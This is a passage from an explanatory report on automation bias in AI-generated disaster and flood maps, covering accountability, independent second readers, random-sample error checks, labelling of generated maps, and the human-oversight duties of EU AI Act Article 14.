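People who know how to check a map may still not bother, especially when someone else would suffer from the error. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants in a simulated flight task accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer automation-bias errors than those who were not accountable.

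This fits the earlier calculation, in which an analyst would lose only five of the 200 hours that a wrong map wastes. Having to explain the decision afterwards makes a longer check worthwhile for the analyst personally. But students who expect to justify themselves once to an experimenter may behave differently from staff who sign a form for every map. After a few hundred maps, staff could start signing out of habit, without checking.

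Accountability can also encourage under-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. An emergency manager who expects criticism for publishing a wrong flood map, but none for withholding a correct one, has a reason to withhold both. A fairer review would examine a sample of rejected maps along with the accepted ones.

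A second person checking the map can catch errors the first one missed, but not errors that the image doesn't show. Suppose one reader finds 70 per cent of the errors. If a second reader is just as good and their mistakes are unrelated, together they find 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent. But if a fifth of the errors can't be seen in the image, each reader must be finding 87.5 per cent of the visible ones to reach 70 per cent overall, and together they find 0.8 × (1 − 0.125²), or 79 per cent. A third reader would add little, and phoning someone on the affected street would help more.

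Skitka and colleagues' 2000 study of instructions also compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong directives as often as the individuals did. Adding a second reader therefore does not guarantee an independent check. The second reader should judge the map before seeing the first reader's opinion and, if possible, use a different source.

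The office also needs a rule for disagreements. If either reader can reject a map and each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct maps, the pair will reject nearly 10 per cent, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. Looking for more evidence when the readers disagree would avoid some of these rejections.

### Checking a random sample

Nobody can visit all 10,000 buildings on a damage map, but a small random sample can show whether the labels have serious problems. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, a check of 60 randomly chosen labels will find at least one error about 95 per cent of the time, because the chance that all 60 are right is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. At 20 minutes per visit, the check takes 20 hours, which a planning office can probably spare but a rescue centre on the first night cannot.

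The result assumes that the checker recognises every wrong label. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one error falls to 78 per cent. A checker who only looks at the same satellite image again can easily miss that many, so they need ground truth, such as a visit or a recent street photograph.

A sample with no errors does not prove that the map has none. If only 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, more than half of all samples of 60 will contain no errors. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, a reviewer needs to check about 300 labels. As a rough rule, the required number is three divided by the error rate.

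Rejecting every map with an error in the sample could exclude useful maps. A map with 1 per cent of its labels wrong may be very useful, yet it would fail the 60-label test 45 per cent of the time. If the office instead checked 200 labels and accepted maps with no more than five errors, about 98 per cent of maps with a 1 per cent error rate would pass, compared with only 6 per cent of maps with a 5 per cent error rate. The office should set the limit before it sees the results, because staff may be tempted to excuse errors in a map they need urgently.

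Reviewers need a separate sample of unflagged buildings to check for missed damage. In the earlier damage-map example, the software missed 100 destroyed buildings among the 9,125 it hadn't flagged. A random check of 60 unflagged buildings would have only about a 48 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. About 270 checks would raise the chance to 95 per cent. An office that mixes flagged and unflagged buildings in one small sample may find several false alarms but no missed buildings, and conclude that the software is too cautious.

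### Labels and rules about generated maps

One Weather Service office published an unlabelled map of invented towns despite the agency's labelling policy, so agencies need to check whether staff follow their rules. Banning generative AI may also discourage staff from asking colleagues to review maps made with it.

Labeling a map only "made with AI" doesn't help readers find errors, and it may lead them to reject a good map. A more useful label would list the parts the software produced, the data it used and what a person checked. For example, from the label "AI-generated base map; road names checked against county data on 3 October", a resident would know that someone had checked the road names but not the shelter locations.

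Some evidence suggests that people differ in how they respond to information about testing. In the West Point experiment, researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials with the first description and 4.6 per cent with the second. The public changed theirs about equally often with both. The cadets' response was sensible, but it couldn't improve their accuracy, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random regardless of the description.

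Model cards are a longer form of documentation that describes an AI model's training data, intended use and known weaknesses. Ziadeh and Knoche cite some research in which model cards increased trust and reduced automation bias, and other research in which they had no effect. None of this evidence comes from studies of maps, and a resident looking at a flood map on a phone is unlikely to read several pages about the model.

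### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias in law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The article covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that provide such systems must enable the people who oversee them to:

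- understand the system's abilities and limits and notice when it is not working properly;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

The duty concerning automation bias is to enable awareness of it, and the provider doesn't have to show that users accept fewer wrong recommendations. A warning in a manual might appear to be enough, although 80 per cent of students in the spacecraft experiment were unprepared for the first missed fault despite a warning. Practice with errors would also help meet the duties concerning understanding the system's limits and noticing malfunctions, but the article doesn't specifically require it.

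Laux and Ruschemeier object that the law gives providers the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, although the bias also depends on the user's motivation and workplace. For example, a provider can't control whether a dispatch centre leaves one person to handle three screens at night. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, but it has no separate duty to make them aware of the bias.

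Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be difficult to enforce. To show that a dispatcher over-relied on a recommendation, a regulator would have to know which decision was right, and often nobody does. If two neighbourhoods need the only available ambulance, the outcome of sending it to one doesn't show what would have happened if it had gone to the other. They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers would have more guidance than the law's brief definition.

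For systems that identify people remotely by biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. There is no similar rule for maps.

Some spatial tools could still count as high-risk. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association, explains that the high-risk list includes AI that assesses emergency calls, and AI that dispatches police, firefighters or medical teams or sets their priorities. Software that uses a map to choose which ambulance to send would probably qualify. A damage map sold specifically for ranking where rescue teams go first might also qualify. The same map sold for estimating reconstruction costs probably would not, even if a rescue team later used it.

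The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* adds AI safety components used in operating road traffic and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. A system that detects flooding and closes a tunnel might belong in this group. Ordinary navigation apps, hurricane maps and land-use maps don't obviously belong in either group. The law also wouldn't have covered the three faulty maps from US agencies in 2026, which were made for use outside the EU.

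The duties for dispatch systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the EU AI Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. RAYVN's *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a software vendor's account, also gives December 2027. The 2 December date applies to the other uses on the Act's high-risk list too, including critical infrastructure. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

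Nobody can yet evaluate how Article 14 works in practice, and no published study appears to have measured whether any rule on labelling, sign-off or second readers reduces the number of wrong maps that agencies publish or act on. An agency with several offices could test a rule by introducing it in randomly chosen offices first and checking samples of both accepted and rejected maps against ground truth. It would also need to record how long each decision took, because a rule that delays every correct flood map by six hours could do more harm than the errors it catches.
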